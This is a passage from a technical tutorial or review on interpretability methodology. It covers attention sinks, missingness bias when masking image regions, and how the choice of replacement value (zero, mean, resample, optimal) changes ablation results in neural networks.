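A head's output depends on its value vectors as well as its attention. Suppose a head gives 0.9 of its attention to the BOS token, whose value vector has length 0.1, and 0.1 to a name, whose value vector has length 2. The BOS token contributes a vector of length 0.09 to the weighted sum, and the name contributes one of length 0.2. An attention map would show the head attending mostly to the BOS token, although the name supplies most of its output.

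The value vector at the BOS token is the same for every text, so even one with a large norm carries no information about which text the model is reading. A researcher can separate this token's contribution from the rest of the head's output by first subtracting position 0's term, with the other attention weights unchanged, and then instead subtracting every other position's term and keeping position 0's. If the first subtraction changes the model's answer and the second does not, the head's effect on that answer comes through the attention sink at position 0.

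The BOS token can be necessary even when a sink head is dispensable, because hiding the token from attention affects every head that uses it, while deleting the sink head removes only one of them. In the example, hiding the token would make softmax rescale the remaining 0.1 to 1. The name's contribution would grow from 0.2 to 2, so a head that had added little to the residual stream would add ten times as much.

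Leaving the BOS token out of the input is less disruptive, because the next token can become the sink. When Peng and colleagues did this, the loss still rose from 2.66 to 2.79 in Llama-3.1-8B, and it also rose in the two smaller Llama models for which they report sink rates. In Mistral it fell slightly, from 2.44 to 2.39. Sok and colleagues cite earlier work by Barbero and colleagues (2025) in which removing the token substantially damaged models trained with it. They conclude that the token can matter to the whole network even though many of the heads that attend to it do not.

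### Idle outlets or carriers of information?

The results so far fit the view that a head puts unneeded attention on a sink, which lets it add almost nothing to the output. Kiya and colleagues trace this view to studies of BERT, an older language model, in which heads gave large weights to punctuation-like separator tokens with small value vectors.

Models whose heads can reduce their output without an attention sink support the view that sinks serve this purpose. Peng and colleagues trained a model of about a billion parameters with gated attention, which uses a learned gate to turn down a head's output. Its sink rate was 0.5%, against 54% for the standard design, and its average score across six benchmarks was slightly higher (54.6 against 52.3). A third model, which reserved some channels of the residual stream for position 0, also averaged 54.6, with a sink rate of 71%. A strong sink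 is therefore not necessary for good performance and does not prevent it.

In *BOS Summary*, Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) instead added information to the sink. At one layer, while the model was reading the prompt, they let the BOS token attend to the entire prompt, including any images. All other attention kept its usual mask. In four vision-language models, average accuracy across four benchmarks was 1.2 to 1.7 percentage points higher than when the same models were asked to reason step by step. The gains are about as large as the reported standard deviations, so they are modest evidence.

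If the gains are real, they suggest that later layers read what is stored at position 0. They do not show that an ordinary BOS token stores anything about the prompt, since the causal mask makes that impossible. The change also weakened the sink and moved attention towards the prompt's words and images, which might itself account for some of the improvement. Zhu and colleagues mention a related method whose developers found that relaxing the mask alone brought only marginal gains.

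An ordinary sink can still convey information through the amount of attention it receives. If a head puts 0.95 of its attention on the BOS token at one word and 0.4 at another, it adds different multiples of the same vector at the two words. A later layer could use that difference as a signal of whether the head has found what it responds to.

The idle-outlet view is a reasonable starting assumption about a deep head with a high score, but an ablation has to confirm it on the task in question. Sok and colleagues make this harder by defining a sink head as one that has a high score *and* hardly matters when ablated, so no sink head can turn out to be important. It is safer to define sink heads by the score alone and measure their importance separately.

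### Longer vectors near the start

The second effect would exist even if no head had a sink, because it comes from averaging. Suppose a head spreads its attention evenly over *n* value vectors, each of length *ℓ*. Its mixture is *a* = (1/*n*) Σ *v*ᵢ, and the squared length of the mixture is

|*a*|² = (1/*n*²) (Σᵢ |*v*ᵢ|² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ *v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ).

The first sum is *nℓ*². If the vectors are uncorrelated, the products in the second sum average out to zero. That leaves |*a*|² ≈ *ℓ*²/*n*, so the length of the mixture is about *ℓ*/√*n*, which is 0.71*ℓ* for two vectors and 0.14*ℓ* for 50. The number of vectors depends only on how far the token is from the start, so the mixture's length indicates the token's position, even though no one designed the model that way.

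An undated blog post, *'Recency bias' in an induction head*, shows how this can look like a head's preference. An induction head continues repeated patterns. If the text contained "A B" earlier and "A" appears again, the head raises the probability of "B". The post tests a two-layer model without feed-forward layers on text where "A" has appeared twice, followed first by "B" and later by "C". With random tokens in between, "B" and "C" were about equally likely when both pairs were far from the end of the text, but "C" became clearly more likely when "A C" was within about four tokens of the end.

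The induction head's attention rose towards later tokens, even in random sequences of 48 tokens with no repeats to find. The rise remained after the author removed the positional embeddings and set seven of the eight first-layer heads to zero, so it may not show that the head tracks how recent a token is. The author tentatively attributes the rise to the averaging effect. Most first-layer heads spread their attention widely, so they write longer vectors near the start than further on, and the induction head reads those vectors when it scores each position. One first-layer head is an exception because it attends mainly to its own position, and its output shrinks much less.

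Whether the head favours early or later tokens also depends on the sign of the averaged part's contribution to the score. If it adds −5 to the score of an early token, it adds about −1 to the score of a token whose average is five times shorter, so softmax favours the later token. A positive contribution would make the head favour early tokens. One test is to rescale the first-layer outputs to equal length at every position, which should flatten the preference if the explanation is right.

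In trained models the decline is milder than 1/√*n*, because value vectors share a common direction that averaging does not cancel. Peng and colleagues add this to the formula. If every value vector has length 1 and a cosine similarity of *α* with the shared direction, the expected squared length is

*α*² + (1 − *α*²) Σ *p*ᵢ²,

where the *p*ᵢ are the attention weights. With *α* = 0 and even weights, this reduces to 1/*n*. At position 0 the single weight is 1, so the squared length is 1, the maximum. In Llama-3.1-8B without a BOS token, they measured a first-layer attention output of length 0.87 at position 0 and 0.59 at position 64. The uncorrelated formula would have predicted 0.11.

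### Checking one head

Suppose a researcher runs "Mary gave the book to John" through a model without a BOS token, sees a head give most of its attention to "Mary", and concludes that the head tracks the subject of the sentence. "Mary" is also at position 0, so the head may attend to that position whatever token is there. The following changes distinguish the two explanations.

| Change | Head that tracks the subject | Sink tied to first place | Sink tied to the BOS token |
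|---|---|---|---|
| Put a BOS token in front | Stays on "Mary" | Moves to the BOS token | Appears at the BOS token |
| Then swap the BOS token with a later word | Stays on "Mary" | Goes to whatever now comes first | Follows the BOS token |
| Replace the BOS token in front with an ordinary word | Stays on "Mary" | Stays at first place | Disappears |
| Put "Yesterday afternoon," in front instead | Stays on "Mary" | Moves to "Yesterday" | No sink |

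The third column describes GPT-2 well, and the fourth describes Mistral approximately. In the Llama models, both kinds of sink can appear at once when the BOS token moves, so the researcher should check both places. A BOS token in the middle of a sentence is also an unusual input, and this, rather than the head, may cause a change in the model's answer. Replacing the token or adding words in front disturbs the model less.

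The added words should be varied and have little to do with the task. Padding the front with copies of one token would spread the sink over all the copies, as in the repetition experiments. Several openings are better than one, because any particular phrase may change the meaning of what follows. In GPT-2, adding words also gives every later token a new positional vector, so a changed result can be due to the new vectors as well as the distance from the start.

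Adding text in front also tests for the averaging effect. Under the 1/√*n* rule, if a head averages 2 vectors at one position and 12 at another, the lengths of the resulting averages differ by a factor of 2.4. Adding 100 tokens in front raises the counts to 102 and 112, which reduces the factor to 1.05. A preference that comes from averaging should therefore nearly vanish, while a real response to recency should remain, because the distances between the original tokens have not changed.

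The researcher should also plot the ablation effect separately for each position. An average effect of 0.02 over 50 positions could be 0.02 everywhere, or 1.0 at position 0 and zero elsewhere. A spike at position 0 points to the sink, and a smooth decline from the start suggests averaging. Repeating the plot with the extra words in front shows whether the spike or decline stays at the beginning of the sequence or moves with "Mary".

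## Removing part of an input without creating new edges

A convolutional network needs a value for every pixel, so a researcher who hides part of an image has to put something else there. The replacement adds an outline, as the grey square over the dog's face did, and the network may respond to that outline instead of to the missing content.

### How a mask adds an outline

Suppose a dog sits on a lawn of even brightness 0.5. The Prewitt filter, with −1s in its left column and 1s in its right, outputs 0 over the lawn. Now suppose a researcher covers a square of lawn with black pixels, which have value 0. Along the square's right side, the filter's left column lies on black and its right column on lawn, so the output is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. Along the left side the output is −1.5, though the original picture had no edge in either place.

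A black square over the dog's face has the same effect. If the researcher then lists the filters whose activations changed most, the Prewitt filter may be near the top because it responds to the square's edges. The score for "dog" has fallen too, so the researcher could mistake the filter for one that processes faces.

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, searched for the smallest mask that would lower a classifier's score. They tried replacing pixels with a constant colour, random noise and a blurred copy of the image. In one picture, the mask found using a constant colour left the object, a pole, in place and added sharp shapes to the sky instead. Constant colours and noise produced such artefacts more easily than blur, because they create stronger contrasts. To discourage the artefacts, Fong and Vedaldi penalised intricate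 masks and shifted each mask by a few pixels at random, so that its effect could not depend on an exact outline.

### Missingness bias

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, measured how much such replacements distort predictions, and named the distortion missingness bias. They removed patches of 16 by 16 pixels from 10,000 photographs in ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. For ResNet-50, a convolutional network, they painted the patches black. ViT-S, a small vision transformer, turns each patch into a token, and its attention layers accept any number of tokens, so they deleted the tokens for the unwanted patches and left the others with their original positions.

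In one example, ResNet-50 classified a photograph of a flatworm as "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which patches were black. ViT-S predicted "flatworm" or, in one case, "sea slug". Across the whole set, with half of each image removed at random, ResNet-50's predictions concentrated on a few classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", while ViT-S's stayed spread over the classes. Once a quarter of the image was black, the classes ResNet-50 switched to had little to do with the original ones.

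Losing content does not explain this well, because the predictions also changed quickly when Jain and colleagues removed the least relevant patches first, which were mostly background. But they judged relevance from the gradients of a ResNet-50, which are a rough guide, so some of those patches may have mattered.

Replacing black with the dataset's average colour, a random colour for each image or a random colour for each pixel gave similar results, so the colour black was not responsible either. Very large patches caused less bias. This would fit with outlines being the cause, since a 16-pixel patch has 3.5 times as much outline for its area as a 56-pixel one. But large patches also leave larger pieces of the picture intact, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the outline.

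These results are several years old, and Jain and colleagues used only random crops and flips to augment their training images. A network trained on images with cut-and-pasted patches might respond differently, so a researcher should repeat the test on the network under study.

### How fill colour changes a LIME explanation

Missingness bias matters most for attribution methods that work by hiding things. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) is a common one:

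1. Divide the image into regions.
2. Make many copies, each with a random selection of regions hidden, and record the network's score for the original class. Jain and colleagues used 1,000 copies.
3. Fit the scores with a weighted sum, score ≈ *w*₀ + Σ *w*ᵢ*z*ᵢ, where *z*ᵢ is 1 if region *i* is visible and 0 if it is hidden. The fitting method, ridge regression, discourages large weights.
4. Report *w*ᵢ as the importance of region *i*.

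The fit cannot tell the loss of a region's content from the arrival of an outline, because both happen whenever *z*ᵢ is 0. Suppose that only a dog's face contributes to the score for "dog", and that an outline lowers the score more when it contrasts more with its surroundings. If the effects simply add up, and ignoring the small shrinkage from ridge regression, LIME gives these weights:

| Region | Effect of losing the content | Outline effect, black fill | LIME weight, black fill | Outline effect, white fill | LIME weight, white fill |
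|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face (medium) | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Sky (bright) | 0 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Grass (dark) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 |

The sky appears most important with black fill and the grass with white fill, and the face comes second both times. The top-two lists for the two fills share one of three distinct regions, so their Jaccard similarity is 1/3.

Jain and colleagues used this measure on real explanations. They ran LIME with eight fill colours, setting red, green and blue each to its minimum or maximum, and compared the lists of top-ranked regions for all 28 pairs of colours. For ResNet-50, the lists agreed barely more than random lists would. For ViT-S with dropped tokens, they agreed perfectly, but only because there was no colour to vary, so the agreement is not evidence that the explanations were correct.

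The researchers also tried the top-*k* test, a standard check on explanations that removes the *k* highest-scoring regions and records whether the prediction changes. If the explanation is good, removing only a few regions should change the prediction. They compared a network's own LIME explanation with one from the same architecture trained from a different random start, one from the other architecture, and a random ranking. For ResNet-50, all four changed predictions at about the same rate. For ViT-S, the network's own explanation worked best, followed by the one from the other ViT-S, while the random ranking and ResNet-50's explanation had little effect.

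The test cannot show whether ResNet-50's explanations were better than random, because it removes regions with the same black patches, which change the prediction wherever they are placed. When Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on images with half the patches blacked out, the retrained network's own explanation outperformed the others.

### When the mask gives away the answer

Retraining makes black patches familiar to a network, but it also lets the network learn from them. The ROAR (remove and retrain) test hides the pixels that an attribution method ranks highest, trains a new network on the altered images, and measures how far accuracy falls. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) showed in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* that the new network can predict the class from the shape of the hidden area.

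Let *C* be the class, *M* the mask and *x*′ the image after filling. *I* stands for mutual information, the number of bits that knowing one thing tells you about another. A vertical bar means "given". Then

*I*(*x*′; *C*) = *I*(*C*; *x*′ | *M*) + *I*(*C*; *M*) − *I*(*C*; *M* | *x*′).

The left side is the class information in the filled image, which limits the accuracy of the retrained network. On the right, *I*(*C*; *x*′ | *M*) is the class information the image gives someone who already knows the mask, which is what the test should measure. *I*(*C*; *M*) is the class information in the mask alone. *I*(*C*; *M* | *x*′) is the class information the mask would add for someone who has already seen the filled image. If the fill makes the mask obvious, this last term is zero and cancels none of the information in the mask.

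Rong and colleagues give the example of a network that classifies whether an object is on the left or the right. Suppose that both cases are equally common, and that an attribution method correctly selects the object, so the mask hides it and leaves only plain background.

| Fill | *I*(*C*; *x*′ given *M*) | *I*(*C*; *M*) | *I*(*C*; *M* given *x*′) | Information left | Best accuracy after retraining |
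|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 bit | 100% |
| Indistinguishable from background | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 bits | 50% |

When the removed pixels are filled with black, the retrained network uses the black area to classify every image correctly. Accuracy does not fall, so an attribution method that found exactly the right pixels gets the worst score on the test.

The leak can be large on real photographs. Rong and colleagues trained a classifier only on the masks that an attribution method produced for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The classifier reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with about 85% for a network given the full photographs.

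### Filling holes from their surroundings

To make the mask harder to detect, Rong and colleagues use noisy linear imputation, which estimates each missing pixel as a weighted average of its eight neighbours. The four that share a side with it have a weight of 1/6 each, and the four diagonal ones 1/12 each. If the side neighbours all have brightness 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, the estimate is 4 × 0.6/6 + 4 × 0.3/12 = 0.5. When neighbouring pixels are missing too, their equations depend on each other, so the method solves them together. It then adds a little random noise so that a network cannot recognise the filled pixels as exact averages.

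The next table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 after removing half the pixels, chosen using one attribution method's ranking. The intact network scored 84.5% on intact photographs. A GAN is a network trained to generate realistic images.

| Fill | Most important half removed: original network | Same: retrained | Least important half removed: original network | Same: retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average colour | 14.7% | 75.0% | 57.6% | 81.3% |
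| Noisy linear | 45.6% | 67.5% | 81.0% | 81.3% |
| GAN | 66.6% | 70.7% | 77.5% | 78.2% |

When researchers replace pixels with the average colour, the network's performance seems to collapse without retraining but barely drop with it. The unfamiliar fill misleads the original network, while a retrained network can use the mask itself as information. Noisy linear imputation narrows this gap. It also passes a simple check, which is that removing the least important half of the pixels should do little harm. The original network loses 3.5 percentage points with this method, compared with 27 with the average colour.

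The rankings of eight attribution methods also became more consistent. Rong and colleagues ranked the methods by removing the most important pixels first, then again by removing the least important first. With retraining, the correlation between the two rankings was −0.01 when they filled the removed pixels with the average colour and 0.61 when they used the new fill. With the new fill, rankings with and without retraining also agreed closely (0.84 and 0.94 for the two orders), so they dropped the retraining and called the result ROAD (remove and debias). ROAD evaluates a method in 33 seconds, compared with 65 minutes for ROAR. On a set of larger food photographs, however, the new fill improved agreement between the two orders with retraining but slightly reduced it without. Agreement between tests is also only indirect evidence of their accuracy, because two tests can share an error.

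ROAR and ROAD both remain in use. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) used them in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*. They ran ROAR on CIFAR-10 with average-colour fill, much the same setup in which Rong and colleagues found the leak, and added ROAD on ImageNet because of that leak.

### Correcting the output instead

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, leave the network unchanged and correct its output. One of their examples is a vision transformer that detected a tumour in a brain scan but predicted "healthy" when black patches covered irrelevant areas and left the tumour visible. Their method, MCal, replaces the network's raw class scores *z* for a masked input with *Wz* + *b*. It learns the matrix *W* and the vector *b* from pairs of masked and intact inputs, using the network's prediction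 on the intact input as the right answer. For the four classes in the brain-scan data, it learns only 20 numbers. Sridhar and colleagues recommend a separate correction for each proportion of the input hidden.

On eight medical datasets of images, exam questions and tables, MCal often reduced the bias more than retraining or changing the architecture did. The MCal paper therefore argues that missingness bias is often a "superficial artifact" of the output. The earlier remedies, retraining and architectural changes, are based instead on the view that the network mishandles masked inputs internally and must learn to process them or be able to ignore the missing parts.

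The main measure in these tests cannot settle that disagreement, because it compares only how often the network predicts each class with and without masking. Suppose that half of 100 scans show a tumour, and masking makes the network predict "healthy" for 90. A correction that switches any 40 of those to "tumour" restores the even split and brings the measured bias to zero, even if it picks the wrong 40. Accuracy is more informative, and Sridhar and colleagues report that it rose after correction at every level of masking on the three datasets they plotted. The scores for masked inputs must therefore still have contained usable information about the class. A single correction for all levels of masking typically did worse than retraining, which suggests that much of MCal's advantage comes from using several corrections.

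Another problem is that MCal is trained to restore the original prediction even when the mask covers the tumour itself, so it may restore "tumour" after the evidence has gone. The MCal paper reports that confidence fell less when the regions ranked most important were hidden, and interprets this as robustness. The correction could also be concealing a real effect of removing those regions.

Correcting the output does not solve the problem for someone studying components, because the filters inside the network still respond to the outlines. The measured effect of ablating one of those filters on a masked image still includes that response. MCal's results show that a simple formula can repair much of the damage to the final scores in these medical tasks, but they do not show where in the network the damage arises. Sridhar and colleagues also did not test ImageNet, where a full correction for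 1,000 classes would require learning about a million parameters and could easily overfit.

### What each way of removing content can answer

| Method | What it removes | What it adds | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or other constant fill | Everything in the region | A sharp outline and a flat area | How does the network respond to this picture with a patch over it? |
| Blur | Fine detail, but not rough shape or colour | A weaker outline | Does the network need the detail? |
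| Imputation | Whatever the surroundings cannot predict | A smooth patch, or invented content | Does the network need what is particular to this region? |
| Dropping tokens | The patch and its position | No outline, but an unusually short sequence | What does the network predict from the remaining patches? |
| Retraining on masked images | Depends on the fill | A different network, which may read the mask | How much class information remains, including the mask's? |

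Blurring reduced missingness bias in Jain and colleagues' tests but did not eliminate it. They could still roughly identify the subject of a completely blurred photograph, so a network may be able to as well. If blurring a face has no effect on a network's output, the network may have recognised the face from its colours.

Noisy linear imputation works best on scattered pixels, which have intact neighbours. In a large hole, it averages inwards from the rim and leaves a smooth blur. A GAN produces sharper results that are harder to detect, but it can invent features. In one of Rong and colleagues' examples, it gave a dog new markings. If the score changes, the invented features may be the cause.

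Dropping tokens avoids creating an outline, but only some architectures allow it. Part of the advantage that Jain and colleagues found came from the transformer itself, since ViT-S was already less biased than ResNet-50 when both had black patches. Dropping the tokens reduced the bias further. When a region cuts across patches, the researcher has to drop every patch it touches and loses some of the surroundings. The remaining tokens also carry their positions, which show where the gaps are, so a network retrained this way could still learn from the mask's shape. Built-in support for missing input doesn't always reduce bias either. Sridhar and colleagues found that XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, became more biased on two of three tabular datasets when they used its support for missing values.

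Retraining can help show what information a dataset contains, but the result describes the new network. A component that matters in the new network may not matter in the original.

### How much of the input to cover

After choosing a suitable fill, the researcher must still decide how much of the input to cover. In *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models*, Han and Kim (2026) studied networks that use an ultrasound clip of the heart to estimate the ejection fraction, the share of blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat. Experts had traced the ventricle in two of the 32 frames, so those were the obvious frames to remove it from.

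Han and Kim replaced the ventricle with pixels sampled from elsewhere in the scan. They argue that zeros would create a black region, which in ultrasound is a signal in its own right and could shift the estimate in an unknown direction. This is a plausible objection to zero fill, but they did not run that version to measure the effect. They also replaced an equally large area away from the ventricle, and defined the network's dependence on the ventricle as

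*u* = |change after replacing the ventricle| − |change after replacing the other area|.

In VideoMAE, a video transformer, replacing the ventricle in every frame moved the estimate twice as much as replacing another area. Replacing them in only the two traced frames made the network seem not to use the ventricle, because the estimate moved by 0.0173 on a scale from 0 to 1 for the ventricle and by 0.0182 for the other area. The proportion of clips in which neither the ventricle nor the region highlighted by the attribution map affected the estimate fell from 95% with two frames replaced to 62% with every frame replaced.

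Covering the ventricle in two frames tests whether the network needs it in those frames while 30 others still show it. Ablating attention heads raises the same redundancy problem. Testing whether the network uses the ventricle at all requires covering it in every frame.

The fill was random, so Han and Kim repeated the whole-clip experiment in two independent batches. The results had a reliability of 0.90 to 0.98, where 1 would mean that random variation in the fill made no difference. Reliable results can still include a response to the fill itself. Pixels drawn one by one reproduce the brightness of the surrounding tissue but lose its texture, so the network may still detect the patch. The comparison with the other area is meant to subtract that response.

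### Masking an irrelevant region of the same shape

That subtraction works best if both masks have the same outline. Han and Kim matched only the area. They divided each frame into a 7 by 7 grid and drew the control cells at random, which usually scatters them. A block of two by four cells has an outline 12 cell-sides long, while the outlines of eight separate cells total 32. If outlines affect the estimate, a scattered control can exaggerate their contribution and make the network's dependence on the ventricle look too small.

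For the dog photograph, the researcher should copy the shape of the face mask, move it to a plain area of lawn and use the same fill. Suppose that hiding the face lowers the score for "dog" by 5 points and hiding the lawn lowers it by 3. Then only 2 of the 5 points can count as evidence about the face. The same comparison works for components, because an edge filter responds to both masks, while a face detector's output changes mainly when the face is hidden.

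The control mask should roughly match the original mask in its distance from the image border and in the contrast along its rim, because a black shape stands out more on a bright lawn than on dark fur. No single location will match perfectly, so it is better to use several. The region it covers must also actually be irrelevant to the prediction. Jain and colleagues hid the people in 21,634 photographs and found that predictions for other objects changed more in a ResNet-50 than in ViT-S. Some of that change could be legitimate, because a person is a clue to what else is in a picture.

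Subtracting the control assumes that the effects of content and outline are additive, which they may not be. If the outline alone pushes the score for "dog" close to zero, for example, losing the face can barely lower it further. So if the two masks have equal effects, the experiment has found no evidence that the network uses the face, but a fill that disturbs the control region less might still reveal some.

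## Choosing what replaces a component's activations

The value that replaces a component's activation affects the result, as the fill for hidden pixels does, and can reverse the conclusion about a head. A head's output usually has a part that is the same on every input and a part that varies. The common methods differ in how they treat the constant part.

### Four replacement values

Let *A*(*x*) be the component's activation on input *x*, and let *X*′ be another input drawn at random from the same dataset. *M*(*x*) is the network's normal output, and *M*(*x*, *a*) is its output when the researcher sets the activation to *a*. E stands for an average over the dataset, and *L* measures how far the altered output is from the normal one.

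| Method | Replacement value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | What happens if the component adds nothing, not even a constant? |
| Mean ablation | E[*A*(*X*′)] | What happens if the component adds its average on every input? |
| Resample ablation | *A*(*X*′) | What happens if the component responds to a different input? |
| Optimal ablation | the *a* that minimises E[*L*(*M*(*X*, *a*), *M*(*X*))] | How close can the network stay to its normal output if the component adds a constant? |

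Li and Janson introduced the last method in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024). They start from the mean and adjust it by gradient descent until the damage stops falling.

Suppose a head writes 3.5 on half of all inputs and 4.5 on the other half, an average of 4, and a later unit computes max(0, *x* − 3), where *x* is the head's output. The unit normally outputs 0.5 or 1.5, an average of 1.

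| Replacement | Output where the head wrote 3.5 | Output where the head wrote 4.5 | Average output | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.25 |
| Mean (4) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Resample | 0.5 or 1.5 | 0.5 or 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Optimal (4) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |

Zero ablation removes all of the unit's average activity, because the head's constant contribution of 4 was keeping the unit above its threshold. Mean ablation preserves the average and removes only the variation. Resampling also preserves the average, but its average squared error is twice that of mean ablation, because half the time it supplies the value from the other kind of input.

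The mean preserves the unit's average output here only because both of the head's values are above the threshold. If the unit computed max(0, *x* − 4), its normal outputs would be 0 and 0.5, but mean ablation would give 0 every time. Optimal ablation, with *L* as the squared change, would use 4.25 and restore the average of 0.25. A mean can also be a value that the component never produces, such as 0 for a neuron whose activation is −5 or 5 equally often.

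### One head, two answers

An informal online post from May 2026 describes a similar disagreement in Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. The author trained an SAE with about 16,000 latents on the residual stream after layer 12, ran the model on 2,000 random sequences that contained a pair "A B" and ended with "A" again, and picked the latent that responded most strongly to this repetition. To find what drives the latent, the author ablated the heads in layer 12 one at a time and measured the change in the latent's activation.

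| Head in layer 12 | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (L12H3) | −57% | +7% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 2 | about 0% | +14% |

The author had begun to write that L12H3 drives the latent, based on the zero-ablation results. Mean ablation removed the evidence for that claim. The author's explanation is that no head output exactly zero during training, so the model reacts unpredictably when one does. A simpler possibility is that L12H3 adds a nearly constant vector that helps keep the latent active, like the constant 4 in the example. This SAE keeps only the 100 most active latents at each position, so removing a constant could push a latent out of the top 100.

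The mean-ablation result does not prove that L12H3 is irrelevant either. The averages came from the same sequences, all of which contain a repetition, so they may preserve the head's response to repetition in general. Averages from sequences without a repetition would test for that. In the same post, ablating head 6 lowered a different latent, which responds to parallel phrasing, by about 30% with either method.

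As a control, the post's author also ablated 50 random latents, which lowered the model's accuracy on the sequences by less than 1 percentage point. Ablating the 50 latents that responded most to repetition lowered it by 10.1 points. This suggests that the chosen latents contribute to the task, but it doesn't show which head drives them. The post covers one model, one layer and artificial sequences, and its author did not try resample ablation. The size of the effects is also uncertain, because the 10.1-point drop became 18.8 and 12.2 points when the author retrained the SAE from two other random starts.

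### Massive activations

A constant can be essential to the whole model. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that a handful of values in the residual stream have magnitudes above 100 and roughly a thousand or more times the median magnitude. In LLaMA2-7B, the two largest average about 2,557 and −1,507, and their standard deviation across texts is only about 5% of their size. Many of these large values are at position 0.

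Sun and colleagues set the massive activations to zero at the layer where they first appear and let the rest of the model run normally. LLaMA2-7B's perplexity on Wikipedia text went from 5.47 to infinity, and its average accuracy on five multiple-choice tests fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. When they instead set the same activations to their averages over 100 other texts, perplexity stayed at 5.47 and accuracy was 68.94%.

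As a control, they zeroed an equal number of median-sized activations and saw no drop in performance. That control matches the number of activations but not the size of the change. Zeroing a median activation in this model changes its value by about 0.2, while zeroing a massive one changes its value by hundreds or thousands.

*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment on many more models, this time with a BOS token. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text for some of these models.

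| Model | Unaltered | Massive activations set to zero | Set to their mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 101.73 | 8.05 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 |
| Phi-4-14B | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |

Zeroing massive activations destroys some models and barely affects others, even within one family, and Owen and colleagues found no clear way to predict which would happen. Replacing the activations with their mean was harmless in every model in the table, which shows that these models do not depend on the small variations from text to text, though they may still depend on the constant value. A researcher who ran only the mean ablation and concluded that massive activations are unimportant would be badly wrong about LLaMA-2-7B.

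### When one position distorts the mean

The mean has to be taken over the right positions. Suppose a channel of the residual stream has the value 1,000 at position 0 and 2 at the other 63 positions of a text. Averaging over all positions gives (1,000 + 63 × 2)/64 ≈ 17.6, a value the channel never takes.

| Position | Normal value | Zero | Pooled mean | Per-position mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 17.6 | 1,000 |
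| 1 to 63 | 2 | 0 | 17.6 | 2 |

The pooled mean removes most of the massive activation at position 0 and makes the channel almost nine times its usual size everywhere else. At the later positions, it moves the channel by 15.6, compared with 2 for zero ablation, even though it is meant to be the gentler method. The pooled mean also depends on the length of the text, and with 1,024 positions it would be about 3. A researcher who repeats a pooled-mean ablation on longer texts changes the intervention without meaning to.

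Owen and colleagues avoided this problem by calculating one mean for massive activations at the first position and another for those at later positions. A simpler fix is to leave the first position out of both the average and the ablation. The experiment then tests the component only at later positions, and the researcher should say so.

A separate mean for each position works well when all the prompts follow a template, so that the seventh token, for example, is always a name. In ordinary text, the seventh token could be anything, and each mean uses only one value per text. A per-position mean can also still be distorted by extreme values. Sun and colleagues found that LLaMA2-7B also has massive activations at the first full stop or line break, which can occur at any position. If 5% of texts have a value of 1,000 at position 10 and the rest have 2, the mean for that position is 51.9. Grouping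 tokens by type as well as position would deal with this. A histogram of the activations before averaging shows whether this is necessary.

### How much of the effect comes from the replacement?

Li and Janson distinguish two ways an ablation can damage a network's performance. Deletion removes information the component carried about the input, and only this damage measures what the component contributed. Spoofing introduces false information, which either makes the network treat the input as a different one or conflicts with the information other components carry about it.

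They use this distinction to argue for optimal ablation. Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation all delete the component's information about the input, so any difference in damage between them must come from spoofing. No value chosen without regard to the input can do less damage than the best constant. Resampling, for instance, does the average damage of many constants, which cannot be less than the damage done by the best one.

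Li and Janson tested the methods on GPT-2 small with the earlier task of completing the sentence about Mary and John, known as indirect object identification (IOI). For each attention head and feed-forward layer, they measured how far an ablation shifted the model's predicted probabilities. They also compared each method's ranking of the components with the ranking from paired prompts, in which the replacement activations come from the same sentence with different random names.

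| Method | Optimal ablation's effect as a share of this method's (median component) | Rank correlation with paired prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

By this reasoning, almost nine-tenths of the zero-ablation effect on a typical component is spoofing. Optimal ablation minimises the effect by design, so its small effects alone do not show that it is more accurate. The rank correlation is better evidence, because paired prompts keep most of the sentence intact and are therefore less likely to introduce conflicting information.

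Optimal ablation can also understate what a component does. The best constant can carry information that all the prompts share, though none about a particular prompt. If a head only signals that the next word should be a name, a constant fitted to IOI prompts can provide the same signal every time, and the head will appear to do nothing. The researcher would have to fit the constant to more varied text to see the head's contribution.

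### Keeping a circuit and replacing everything else

The replacement matters even more when a researcher tests a circuit, a set of components and connections that supposedly performs a task by itself. The usual test ablates everything outside the circuit, which can be most of the network. For IOI, the score is the difference between the right name's logit and the wrong name's, as a percentage of the same difference in the intact model. "Interpretability in the Wild", which identified the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, reported a score of 87%.

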